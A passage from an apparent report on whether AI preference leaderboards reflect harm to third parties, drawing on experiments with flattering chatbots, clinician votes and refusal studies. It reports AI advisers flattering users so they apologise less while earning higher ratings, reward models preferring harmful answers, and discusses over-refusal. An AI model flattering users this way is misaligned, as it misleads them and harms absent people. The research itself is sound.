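In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the experimental results but questioned the method. Meng objected that popular online comments and expert replies may not capture how people talk in ordinary life, where they flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that they had chosen judges with no stake in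 the quarrel, and that a second baseline of paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether comparing the AI with people close to the user would have shown a wider or a narrower gap.

A disinterested judge is the right comparison for assessing harm to third parties. Even if the man who is tired of caring for his mother alone would hear the same flattery from his friends, that does not help his sister.

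### Three experiments on quarrels

The experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum in which commenters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the commenters. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

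In the third experiment, participants recalled a real quarrel of their own, for example about excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. They discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

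Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves to keep it from happening again. The average of these three ratings measures their willingness to repair the quarrel. They also rated how far they had been in the right, the quality of the answers, their trust in the adviser (from 0 to 7), and how likely they were to return with similar questions. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version on each rating.

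| Rating | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801) | Real quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its abilities | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likely to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

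The effects are smaller for real quarrels than for imagined ones, but they are in the same direction. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people thought they were or how much they wanted to make amends. Telling them that an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference either, although they rated the same words lower when they thought an AI had written them.

In the imagined quarrels, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

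The live chat transcripts suggest a reason. Cheng and colleagues used an AI model, checked against human labels, to find answers that mentioned the other person or encouraged the user to consider that person's point of view. The flattering version's answers did both less often, and fewer than one in ten raised the other person's perspective. The researchers offer this difference only as a possible mechanism because they did not vary it separately.

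### Why this is close to a direct test

Participants in the live chats were in much the same position as a voter on Arena. They described a situation in their own words, read the answers and judged them, while the person they had quarrelled with took no part. They rated the flattering version higher for quality, and those who had talked to it were less inclined to apologise. If apologies matter to the people who receive them, the higher-rated version was worse for the absent person.

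In the small model, willingness to repair stands in for h, the harm to the other person, and the quality rating stands in for the vote. On average, participants rated the flattering answers higher, whereas a voter who perceived the harm and gave it full weight would have rated them lower. Participants may not have recognised the flattery. Many described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair", and such descriptions were about as common for the critical version.

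Stanford's report on the study (2026) suggests that the wording hid the flattery. One user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Such a reply reads like analysis, so readers have little reason to suspect that it leaves out the girlfriend's side.

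### What the participants did not do

The experiments measured only what people intended to do, and people may apologise once they have calmed down or fail to apologise after promising to. There is some evidence that people act on AI advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, though the study relied on self-reports. The review also cites evidence that people adopt moral advice less often when the reasons given for it are bad.

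Nobody questioned the other person in the quarrel. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, either. Some participants may have been blameless, and for them the flattering response was right and an apology would have rewarded the wrong person. Fault is less ambiguous in the imagined quarrels because a crowd of strangers had judged the writer to be at fault, but the other person was a character in a story.

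The experiment also compared two extremes, a version that approved of the user and one that condemned them. The gap in willingness to repair could therefore come from flattery discouraging apologies, criticism encouraging them, or both. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because, in their tests, people often read neutral answers as approval.

Each participant rated a single adviser, whereas a voter on Arena sees two answers to the same prompt and might spot the flattery more easily next to a franker answer.

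### When people could choose

A follow-up by an overlapping team filled two of these gaps. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person talked briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one challenged them. Participants then chose the version they most wanted to keep talking to.

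The flattering version won 54.6% of the 500 choices. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two won 125 and 102. If people kept the same odds when comparing two models at a time, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the flattering version would win about 69% of comparisons with the stronger of the other two and 73% with the weaker. The smaller margin equals a lead of about 136 rating points, more than twice the distance between first and tenth place in LMArena's sample ranking from 2025.

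The flattering version's advantage would be much smaller on a real leaderboard, because most prompts do not ask for advice on personal problems. The question also differed from Arena's, since a person might want to keep talking to one model but think another gave the better answer. Those who chose the flattering version were more likely than the others to report that it understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice.

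People prefer flattery even when a neutral answer is available, but there is weaker evidence that flattery harms the other person when it is compared with a neutral answer. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 people and found that, after one conversation, the flattering version did not make users blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral version did. The test measured blame and perspective-taking, and people who don't blame the other party more may still fail to apologize. But the result suggests that part of the gap in the original experiments arose because the critical adviser prompted people to make amends.

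No independent team appears to have repeated the original comparison. The closest repetition of the live chat is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which all 2,610 participants talked to a flattering model. The groups differed in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another read only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no measurable effect. A third group read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement had harmed people's relationships.

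The two explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the model and their likelihood of returning to it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The fourth group also rated the model's answers lower. But no banner meaningfully changed people's willingness to repair the quarrel. A model's rating could therefore fall because voters had become suspicious of it, even if the people they had quarrelled with were no better off.

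### When doctors do the voting

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians voted on AI answers to medical questions, so a patient whom bad advice could injure was a third party to the vote. The votes came from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. About 42% of the 9,236 prompts resembled descriptions of a patient, and the rest were shorter or more general questions.

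More than 730 clinicians from at least 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on the answers of 13 models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or below meant an answer was unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. The researchers could therefore check whether clinicians voted for the answers they considered safer.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
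|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

These figures cover about 5,160 comparisons with full scores. Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns and stress that up to 46% of votes carried no positive signal about safety. But in most of those cases, the clinician saw no difference in safety and had to decide on something else. When clinicians scored one answer as less harmful, they voted for it about 93% of the time, compared with 97% for an answer they scored as more accurate.

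On this evidence, clinicians gave a lot of weight to harm they noticed. Some of the agreement may be a halo effect, in which a person who likes an answer rates it higher on every criterion. Even so, the result is very different from the votes on ethical refusals. One reason may be that a doctor's job is to act in the patient's interest, while Arena's voters have no such duty to a waiter or a landlord. Another may be that a safe medical answer usually helps the doctor too.

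The scores don't capture harm that clinicians missed. The clinician who voted also gave the safety score, so if she overlooked a dangerous dose, neither her vote nor her score would reflect it. Clinicians also agreed less about accuracy than about broader qualities such as fairness. No patient was treated based on these answers, and the researchers note that their scores do not measure what would have happened to a patient who was.

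The paper's other main argument is about what drives votes. A statistical model that used only length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than one that used only accuracy and harmlessness (fit scores of 0.588 and 0.551). A model with all the features scored 0.731, far below the sum of those two scores, so the two groups of features overlap heavily. Complete answers are often more accurate too, and completeness is hard to call a surface feature when a missing warning can hurt a patient.

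The ranking of whole models is weaker evidence. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, came first in the votes, although 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second with 7.2%. But the models were not tested on the same cases, and some of the lower-ranked ones had to read heart traces, which nearly every model got wrong. Across the 12 models with results listed in the paper, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, or practically none. One of the paper's charts shows −0.61, which does not follow from the listed results. The paper's failure rates for short and long cases, 22% and 37%, are also higher than any listed model's.

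Elhassan and colleagues also recalculated the ranking after reversing each vote in which the clinician had scored the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the order of the models, but it can correct only for harm that the clinician noticed.

### Harm to the voter and harm to someone else

The flattery experiments mix two ways a rating can fail. A voter can misjudge what is good for her, or she can judge it correctly while the answer harms someone else. In the small model, voters know v, the private value of an answer. If v̂ ("v-hat") is instead the value a voter believes the answer has, her vote depends on v̂ − λĥ, and it can go wrong because v̂ differs from v or because λĥ differs from h.

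The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is evidence of the first failure. It assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging adviser, or to none. Those with the flattering adviser found the conversations more helpful throughout, but ended up less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and they did not spend less time with others. Still, if their social lives mattered to them, they were giving high ratings to an adviser that was doing them some harm.

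If a brother stops speaking to his sister on a flattering model's advice, his vote on that advice may not reflect the harm to either of them. He may come to miss her, which would make the answer worse for him than he thought when he voted. She loses a brother whether or not he regrets it. Cheng and colleagues measured the user's side of such a quarrel, and their main concern is that users lose the ability to correct themselves. The sister's loss therefore has to be inferred from the missing apology.

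Someone who gets a convincing fake bank message from an AI and uses it to steal money has correctly judged what the answer was worth to him. He would vote the same way a month later, whereas the brother's later opinion might reveal an error.

The same mistake can harm the voter or someone else, depending on who votes. Suppose an AI recommends too high a dose of a drug but explains its answer more clearly than another AI that gets the dose right. If the patient asked the question and votes for the clearer answer, she has misjudged her own interest. If her doctor asked and votes for it, the doctor gets an answer that is quick to read and easy to use, but the patient takes too much of the drug.

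## What can a reader conclude from a high place in a preference ranking?

A high place on a preference leaderboard shows that voters generally preferred the model's answers to the ones shown beside them, on prompts the voters wrote themselves. How far this preference generalizes depends on who voted, what they asked and what the operator corrected for.

*SEAL Showdown* (2025), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, introduces a leaderboard built from votes in the company's own chat application. The application occasionally asks users to compare their model's reply with another model's. Of these users, 88.6% have a college degree, and their median age is 31. About 65% of the prompts are in English. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%, and most of the rest are questions, small talk and requests to write something.

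In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led the board with 1112.6 points, and Claude Opus 4.1 was second with 1093.6. By the Bradley–Terry formula, voters would prefer GPT-5 Chat to Claude Opus 4.1 in about 53 comparisons out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two lowest of the 13 models, had 1000 points and would beat GPT-5 Chat about a third of the time.

These scores leave out some of what the voters liked. Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. It regards length, formatting and loading time as distractions from a model's real abilities, so it estimates their effects and removes those from the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before this correction and fourth after it, and both rankings are fair summaries of the same votes.

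A reader can conclude that mostly young, highly educated users of one chat application slightly preferred GPT-5 Chat's answers to everyday prompts, after Scale AI adjusted for style. The ranking does not show whether the answers were correct or how they affected anyone else.

### From "most liked" to "best"

People often draw a larger conclusion from a high rank. On Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the winner is the company in first place on the Arena leaderboard. If two models are still tied at the end, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

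The rule is sensible because bettors need a result that nobody can dispute, and Arena publishes a number that anyone can check. Those who read the terms know what they are betting on. But a person who sees only the title and the odds will take the odds as a forecast of which company will have the best model. The bettors were in fact forecasting which company's answers Arena's voters would like most.

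### What the developers count

"Best" could mean many things, but the companies that compete on leaderboards have published their own descriptions of how a good model behaves, so their models can be judged by a standard the companies set themselves.

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that directly shapes their behaviour, according to the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The document separates the people whose instructions Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should weigh. A user belongs to both groups, while the waiter in the diner's complaint belongs only to the second. When users' wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties or society, Anthropic wants Claude to do what is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people.

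Anthropic also lists factors that should affect the weight of a possible harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, and whether the user could easily have found the same information elsewhere. On a leaderboard, an answer loses at most one vote, however severely it harms a third party.

The same document suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and ask which reply would be the best policy for the whole group. Anthropic thinks some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one person in 1,000, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. If a model follows this advice and refuses all 1,000, the 999 harmless people get nothing, and most of them would vote for a rival that answered, correctly judging that it served them better. Judging by Pasch's Arena data,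 even a refusal that was the best policy would probably lose nearly every vote.

This standard differs from social value in the small model, where a pound lost by the waiter counts as much as a pound gained by the diner. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, but not to represent that side's interests. It also treats harm that an AI model causes directly as generally worse than harm that a person freely chooses to do with its help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar. An AI model could therefore meet this standard while helping with a complaint that loses the waiter more than the diner gains, because the diner decided to send it.

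OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance is now organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", a phrase broad enough to include the waiter.

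An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more explicit about the conflict. OpenAI aims to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and it asks what a model should do when a user wants help in harming another person, where being helpful conflicts with minimising harm. OpenAI settles such conflicts by ranking instructions, placing fixed rules that no user can override above a user's request. It also considers it an error for a model to share inaccurate and damaging information about a person, which may then spread on social media. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

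Anthropic and OpenAI both count the effects on other people as part of how well a model answers, but a vote on a preference leaderboard includes those effects only if the voter thinks of them and cares about them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are not evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec.

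### When the two rankings agree

A preference ranking can still put models in the same order as a ranking by social value. Suppose that users' votes rank models by V, a model's average monthly value to a user. Votes do this only roughly, because they leave out how strongly people feel. If H is the average harm that a user's answers do to other people in a month, then social value is V − H.

If users prefer model A to model B, the order by social value is the same as long as

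H(A) − H(B) < V(A) − V(B)

In words, the extra harm that A does must be smaller than the extra satisfaction it gives. This holds in several situations.

If no model harms anyone, the left side is zero and satisfaction determines the order. The left side is also zero if all models do equal harm, but that would require people to use them in the same way. Suppose two models write equally damaging complaints, but one makes complaining so pleasant that its users send twice as many. That model does twice as much harm per user.

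The two rankings also agree if harm falls as satisfaction rises, because A then pleases its users more than B does and also does less harm. The votes on MOOVE suggest this pattern, as clinicians there rarely chose an answer they had scored as more harmful. The experiments on flattery suggest the opposite, since people gave higher ratings to the adviser that left them less inclined to apologise. Nobody has established which pattern is more common across all the uses of a model.

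Finally, the rankings would agree if voters foresaw every harm and gave it full weight, so that their satisfaction already included other people's losses, and if the leaderboard also recorded how strongly they felt. Without that record, the wrong model can still rank first even when voters give harm to others full weight.

### When the order flips

In this invented example, model A is worth $2 more per month to each user than model B. That advantage is small compared with the $98 a month in the survey that Caoui used, as it might be for models ranked next to each other near the top of a leaderboard. Model A also causes one extra $50 loss to somebody else for every 20 months of use, perhaps because it is slightly more likely to add a damaging detail to a complaint.

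| | Model A compared with model B, per user per month |
|---|---|
| Worth to the user | +$2.00 |
| Loss to others ($50 ÷ 20) | −$2.50 |
| Social value | −$0.50 |

Users prefer A, and A ranks higher. But for every 20 months of use, A's users gain $40 in total while a stranger loses $50, so B is the better model by 50 cents per month of use. With a million users, A's users would gain $2 million a month and other people would lose $2.5 million.

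The two models break even at one loss every 25 months of use. If losses came once every 30 months, they would cost others about $1.67 a month, and A would rank first on both counts. If they came once every 15 months, they would cost others about $3.33 a month, and A would rank first only in the ratings. An investigator who knew only that the frequency lay somewhere between once every 15 months and once every 30 could not tell which model was better, however precisely she knew the ratings.

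Very few users would notice anything. In any month, about 19 in 20 cause no extra loss. Even if users learned of every loss before voting, and cared about the stranger as much as about themselves, only one voter in 20 would choose B. The other 19 would still choose A because it is better for them. The leaderboard would therefore put the worse model first, with 95% of the votes, although everybody had voted conscientiously.

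The smaller the gap in satisfaction between two models, the less harm to third parties it would take to reverse their order if that harm were counted. A reader should therefore trust the order of two models at opposite ends of a leaderboard more than the order of the top two, even when so many people have voted that the top two's margins of error no longer overlap.

### Which uses are affected

Suppose a pupil revising for an exam asks two models to explain quadratic equations and votes for the explanation he finds easier to follow. If that explanation contains a mistake, he loses marks, but nobody else is worse off. In mathematics and private study of this kind, harm to third parties is close to zero for every model, so a preference ranking is probably close to a ranking by social value, apart from voters' errors about what an answer is worth to them.

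However, the subject of a prompt is an imperfect guide to whether the answer could harm third parties. An engineer may ask for the same kind of algebra to find the load a balcony can bear, and the people who will stand on it do not vote. One person may ask for a short program to sort his holiday photographs, and another for one to manage a clinic's appointments. How the answer will be used is a better guide. Scale AI sorts its prompts by kind of task, such as coding, small talk or generating text, which would put an eviction notice and a birthday poem in the same category.

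A high ranking is a less reliable sign of social value when the answers give advice about other people, as the quarrel between the brother and sister showed. Such advice concerns someone who is absent, and voters tend to be less pleased by a reply that takes that person's side. The gap between satisfaction and social value may therefore be large, and votes may consistently favor replies that side with the voter.

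When users ask for persuasive writing, whether a better answer does more harm depends on the claim. Suppose a woman who sells food supplements asks for a leaflet claiming that her pills cure back pain. A more convincing leaflet pleases her more and misleads more customers. If a nurse asks for a leaflet to persuade parents to vaccinate their children, a more convincing one protects more children. Both would vote for the more persuasive model. A ranking based on such votes would measure persuasiveness well, but a reader could not tell from it whether the model wrote leaflets for honest and dishonest causes alike.

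The harm from images of real people depends on whether a model will fulfil a request. An image-editing rating measures how much voters liked the results, so neither a high nor a middling place shows which requests the model will fulfil, as the standings of xAI's models illustrated.

What a reader can conclude also depends on how she will use the ranking. Someone choosing a model to help her learn Italian wants to know how useful it will be to her, and other learners' votes are good evidence of that. A housing authority choosing a model to draft letters to tenants needs to know how the letters affect the tenants, and votes by the staff who request the letters would be much weaker evidence of that.

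### Other signals from users

Leaderboards are only one of the ways in which companies learn what people like. The others mostly draw on the same people.

| Signal | What people do | Is the rater the requester? |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up button | Approve or reject a single answer | Yes |
| A/B test | Use one of two versions that the company assigns at random, while it compares their ratings or behaviour | Yes |
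| Retention | Come back to a product, or stop | Yes |
| Market share | Use or pay for one product instead of another | Often, but an employer or school may choose for its users |
| Reward model trained on users' choices | Choose between answers, from which developers build software that predicts such choices | Yes |
| SEAL Showdown | Compare two answers in the middle of their own chat | Yes |

A user who presses a thumbs-up button sees only one answer, which makes it harder to notice that a franker or more considerate reply was possible. An A/B test has the same limitation, because each person uses only one version, but it lets the company compare anything it records about the two groups, including complaints. The company could in principle count harm to outsiders too, but it would have to look for those people, since they are in neither group.

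Retention gives users more time for second thoughts than a vote does. If the brother comes to regret cutting off his sister, he may stop asking the model for advice, and the company will lose a user. But he would have to connect his regret to the model's advice. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people found the flattering adviser more helpful throughout. And the man who uses forged bank messages to steal money has good reason to keep using the model.

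Market share can reflect harm to strangers in ways that Arena's votes cannot, because customers know which company they are dealing with. After Grok's pictures appeared on X, for example, users could leave in protest, and governments could block access. An organisation may also have to pay for harm to others. If a hospital is liable when a wrong dose injures a patient, it has a reason to buy the safer model even if its doctors prefer another. Its purchase then reflects the patient's loss, but only to the extent that the law makes the hospital pay for it. Market share also depends on price, advertising and which product comes preinstalled, so it is a poor measure of satisfaction as well.

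Developers use reward models to train AI models as well as to measure preferences. They first train the reward model on many choices between answers, until it can predict which of two new answers a person would prefer. They then train the AI model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the users who made the choices ignored harm to others, the AI model learns to ignore it too, in conversations with people who never voted. The reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on helpfulness alone often gave the harmful answer the higher score.

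Developers can also hire people to compare answers to prompts that somebody else wrote. A paid rater gains nothing from a convincing bank fraud, so she may judge it more severely than the person who asked for it. But she isn't the victim either, and she answers whatever question her employer asks.

On Showdown, people vote during conversations they were already having. The chat continues from the answer they chose, and the application encourages them to switch to the model that wrote it. Scale AI considers this more natural than a site where people compare two unfamiliar models with no earlier conversation. These votes better measure what an answer is worth to its user because they are closer to actual use. Fewer people, for instance, are likely to request a fake bank message just to see what happens. Because people are more often voting on answers they need, the user is also more likely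 to send the complaint he voted for.

### Can safety tests cover the rest?

A defender of preference leaderboards can accept that votes don't register harm to third parties and reply that no measure has to cover everything. On this view, a leaderboard should show which answers people like, safety researchers should test for harm, and readers should look at both.

Much of this is right. A rating that mixed satisfaction with estimates of harm would be harder to interpret, and voters would no longer know what they were contributing to. Arena has added separate measures, including its Alignment Index. But that index mostly concerns whether an agent served its user faithfully, and an agent that faithfully sent the diner's unfair complaint could score well on it.

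The reply also depends on safety tests that look for the relevant harms. Buyers can safely choose houses by taste if inspectors have already checked the wiring. Anthropic's constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions, which cover such things as weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on power grids and child sexual abuse material. The waiter's lost shifts, the bookkeeper's misleading reference and the estranged sister are far less serious than anything on that list. Anthropic leaves most cases to Claude's judgement, case by case. Testers can check fairly easily whether a model refuses to help build a bomb, but it is much harder to write a test with an agreed correct answer for a complaint that is slightly unfair to a waiter.

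Even with good harm tests, a reader would have to combine their results with the ranking. Suppose one model leads by 20 rating points but fails a harm test 3% of the time, while its rival fails 2% of the time. Rating points and failure rates have no common unit, so the reader cannot subtract one from the other. She has to decide how many rating points would offset one extra failure per hundred, which depends on how serious the failures are and how often people make such requests outside the test.

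Training a model to rank higher can also change how it performs on safety tests. A company that raises its rating by training on users' choices may also be making its model more flattering or more compliant. A safety test from before that training would then be out of date. The developer would need to repeat the test after each round of training and look for the particular harms that the training might encourage.

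The division of labour works best when models must pass safety tests before they enter the ranking. The tests only have to make the remaining differences in harm smaller than the differences in satisfaction. In the invented example, suppose a reliable test let through only models that caused a $50 loss at most once in 40 months of use. Model A could then do at most $1.25 a month more harm than B, so its $2 advantage would keep it first. If two models were only $1 apart in satisfaction, the same test would leave their order in doubt.

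## Who would have to be asked, and what, to bring the harm in?

A test that admits only models causing a $50 loss at most once in 40 months requires somebody to count the losses, and votes can't provide that count. An operator who wanted the count could ask voters a different question, ask people who had no part in the request, ask the people who stand to lose, or estimate the harm without using votes.

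### A second question for the voter

The simplest change to Arena would be to add another pair of buttons. After choosing the answer she prefers, the voter would use them to say which answer is better for everyone affected, including herself.

The operator would have to keep replies about personal preference separate from replies about the public good. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* criticizes pairwise comparisons for mixing the two, and describes how OpenAI trained an earlier model, InstructGPT. The people comparing its answers had to consider whether each was helpful, honest and harmless, but the training merged their judgements into a single signal.

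With the extra question, the diner would vote for the sharper draft on the original question and, if he answered honestly, for the plain draft on the new one, because the new question asks him to set λ to 1. When a voter's two answers differ, the operator learns that the voter saw a conflict between their own interest and someone else's, which a single vote would not show.

The question does not change the perceived harm, ĥ. If the diner thinks the manager will almost certainly ignore the complaint, he picks the sharper draft both times. The brother who believes his own account can sincerely reply that cutting off his sister is best for everyone. The man who wants a fake bank message can lie, since he faces no penalty for a false reply.

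The second reply may also just echo the first. Zheng and colleagues asked participants to rate how ethically appropriate an answer was separately from how satisfied they were. The kind of answer explained about 22% of the variation in the ethical ratings, and participants' ratings of how the model had behaved clustered tightly with how satisfied and helped they felt.

The jobseeker's eighty cover letters harm no one in particular, so he could honestly say the better-written one is better for everyone. To record his view that applicants should write their own, the operator would have to ask instead which answer he would want every applicant to get.

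*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale) analysed survey responses in which 1,500 people described how an AI should always behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries. About 21% asked the AI to keep people safe. Some meant the user, some meant humanity as a whole, and some meant other people whom a user might hurt, as in "Don't help terrorists". A few respondents distinguished between what users want and the greater good.

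The respondents disagreed about how far an AI should go. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and the rest had mixed feelings. One person's fiction had been flagged, and another complained that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. The responses averaged 40 words, and the two people who sorted them into categories agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough. Someone would still have to work out what a general rule, such as one against helping terrorists, implies for an ordinary case like a complaint about a waiter.

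### Raters who did not make the request

Developers can pay people to judge answers to other people's prompts, but they often use another AI model instead. The model reads the prompt and both answers and picks the better one.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two such judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, decide the same 49,938 Arena battles in which he had studied refusals. Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles with voters, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. These figures exaggerate the difference because the AI judges declared far fewer ties. The table therefore leaves ties out and gives the share of the remaining battles that each kind of refusal won.

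| Refusal | Arena voters | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The gap is wide for ethical refusals and narrow for technical ones. Pasch also estimated the penalty after controlling for answer length and whether the opponent had refused. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with voters, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Voters penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges did the opposite.

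Pasch suggests this is because companies train the judges to follow safety guidelines, so a judge may treat another model's refusal as a sign of good behaviour. He did not observe the training and does not claim to have shown the cause. His explanation is compatible with a kind of concern for others, since the guidelines exist partly to protect them.

For a leaderboard, it matters whether the judges' verdicts depend on the harm. A judge that weighed other people's interests would favour refusals that protected someone and reject those that protected nobody. Pasch's comparison does not separate these two kinds of refusal. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, so a judge that favoured refusals in general could have produced the same figures.

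There is some evidence that AI judges react to the surface wording of a request. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse harmless questions, reports that AI judges could label a question toxic because it contained the word "illegal", even though it asked which stock-trading methods are illegal. To deal with this, the researchers had a model without moderation answer the question, then checked whether the answer was dangerous.

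Disinterested raters, human or AI, would give a second estimate of ĥ, unaffected by the voter's wish to have the answer. But they read the same text as the voter, so they could not tell the two worlds apart either. AI judges also bring in their developers' views about what a model should refuse. Pasch worries that if developers use such judges both to train and to evaluate models, a narrow idea of responsible behaviour could reinforce itself.

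### The people who stand to lose

The waiter could be asked directly, and the all-affected principle in political theory holds that he should be. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) links it to an old Latin maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) gives the modern version, that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it.

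In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin drew a surprising conclusion from the all-affected principle. Lagerspetz (2015) sets out and criticises that conclusion in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Who is affected often depends on what people decide. The waiter loses shifts if the diner sends the sharper draft, but perhaps nobody does if he sends the plain one. If only people affected by the actual decision could vote, the waiter's right to vote on the drafts would depend on which draft won.

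Goodin therefore included everyone whom any of the options could affect. Nearly everybody then has a possible interest in nearly every decision, because an hour or a dollar spent on one thing could have gone to something else. He accepted that in principle people should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", but conceded that this could not be put into practice.

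He also thought it harmless to include too many people, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people with little at stake often vote from prejudice or mistaken ideas about their interests. He imagines a thousand affected people voting alongside a million unaffected ones. Even if the million voted by coin toss, they would typically produce a majority of about a thousand one way or the other, and they would overturn the unanimous wish of the affected about one time in six. Opening each Arena battle to all of Arena's users would overwhelm the waiter's vote in the same way.

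Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes a narrower version for states in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*. It would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to take. If an operator used the same foreseeability test, the waiter, the landlord and the sister would qualify. So would the buyer of the used car, since somebody will foreseeably buy it. But the vote is over before she answers the advertisement, and until then nobody can send her a ballot.

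Suppose the waiter does vote. His vote and the diner's would cancel out, although he stands to lose £50 and the diner to gain £5. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests. That would give the waiter ten times the diner's weight, and the plain draft would win. But to weight the votes, the operator would already need to know the two amounts it was trying to find out.

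Other people can stand in for those who can't be reached. Lagerspetz says that someone may represent the interests of people not yet born, but that this isn't participation, because they never authorised anyone to speak for them. He allows that it might still lead to better decisions. The lack of authorisation matters less on a leaderboard, since the operator wants information more than consent. A panel of waiters would know better than the diner how often managers act on complaints and what a lost shift costs. Used-car buyers could say what they would have paid if they had known about the brakes.

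The people on such panels have interests of their own. Landlords would give the tenant's letter about the boiler a low rating because the letter is effective, so the operator would have to hear from tenants too and compare what each side stood to gain or lose. The panel would also have to read the conversations. To learn whether the manager's guess about his employee was harmful, the operator would have to show strangers her emails and the suggestion that she is pregnant.

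The operator could instead ask the waiter, a month later, what had happened. Of these ways of asking, only this one could distinguish the two worlds, because the waiter would report the harm itself, h, and not a forecast of it. But Arena doesn't know who the waiter is or whether the diner sent either draft, and the waiter may not know that an AI wrote the complaint. A public form for reporting harm would also miss some harm, because people like the manager's employee don't know that there is anything to report.

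### Adding up what each person gains and loses

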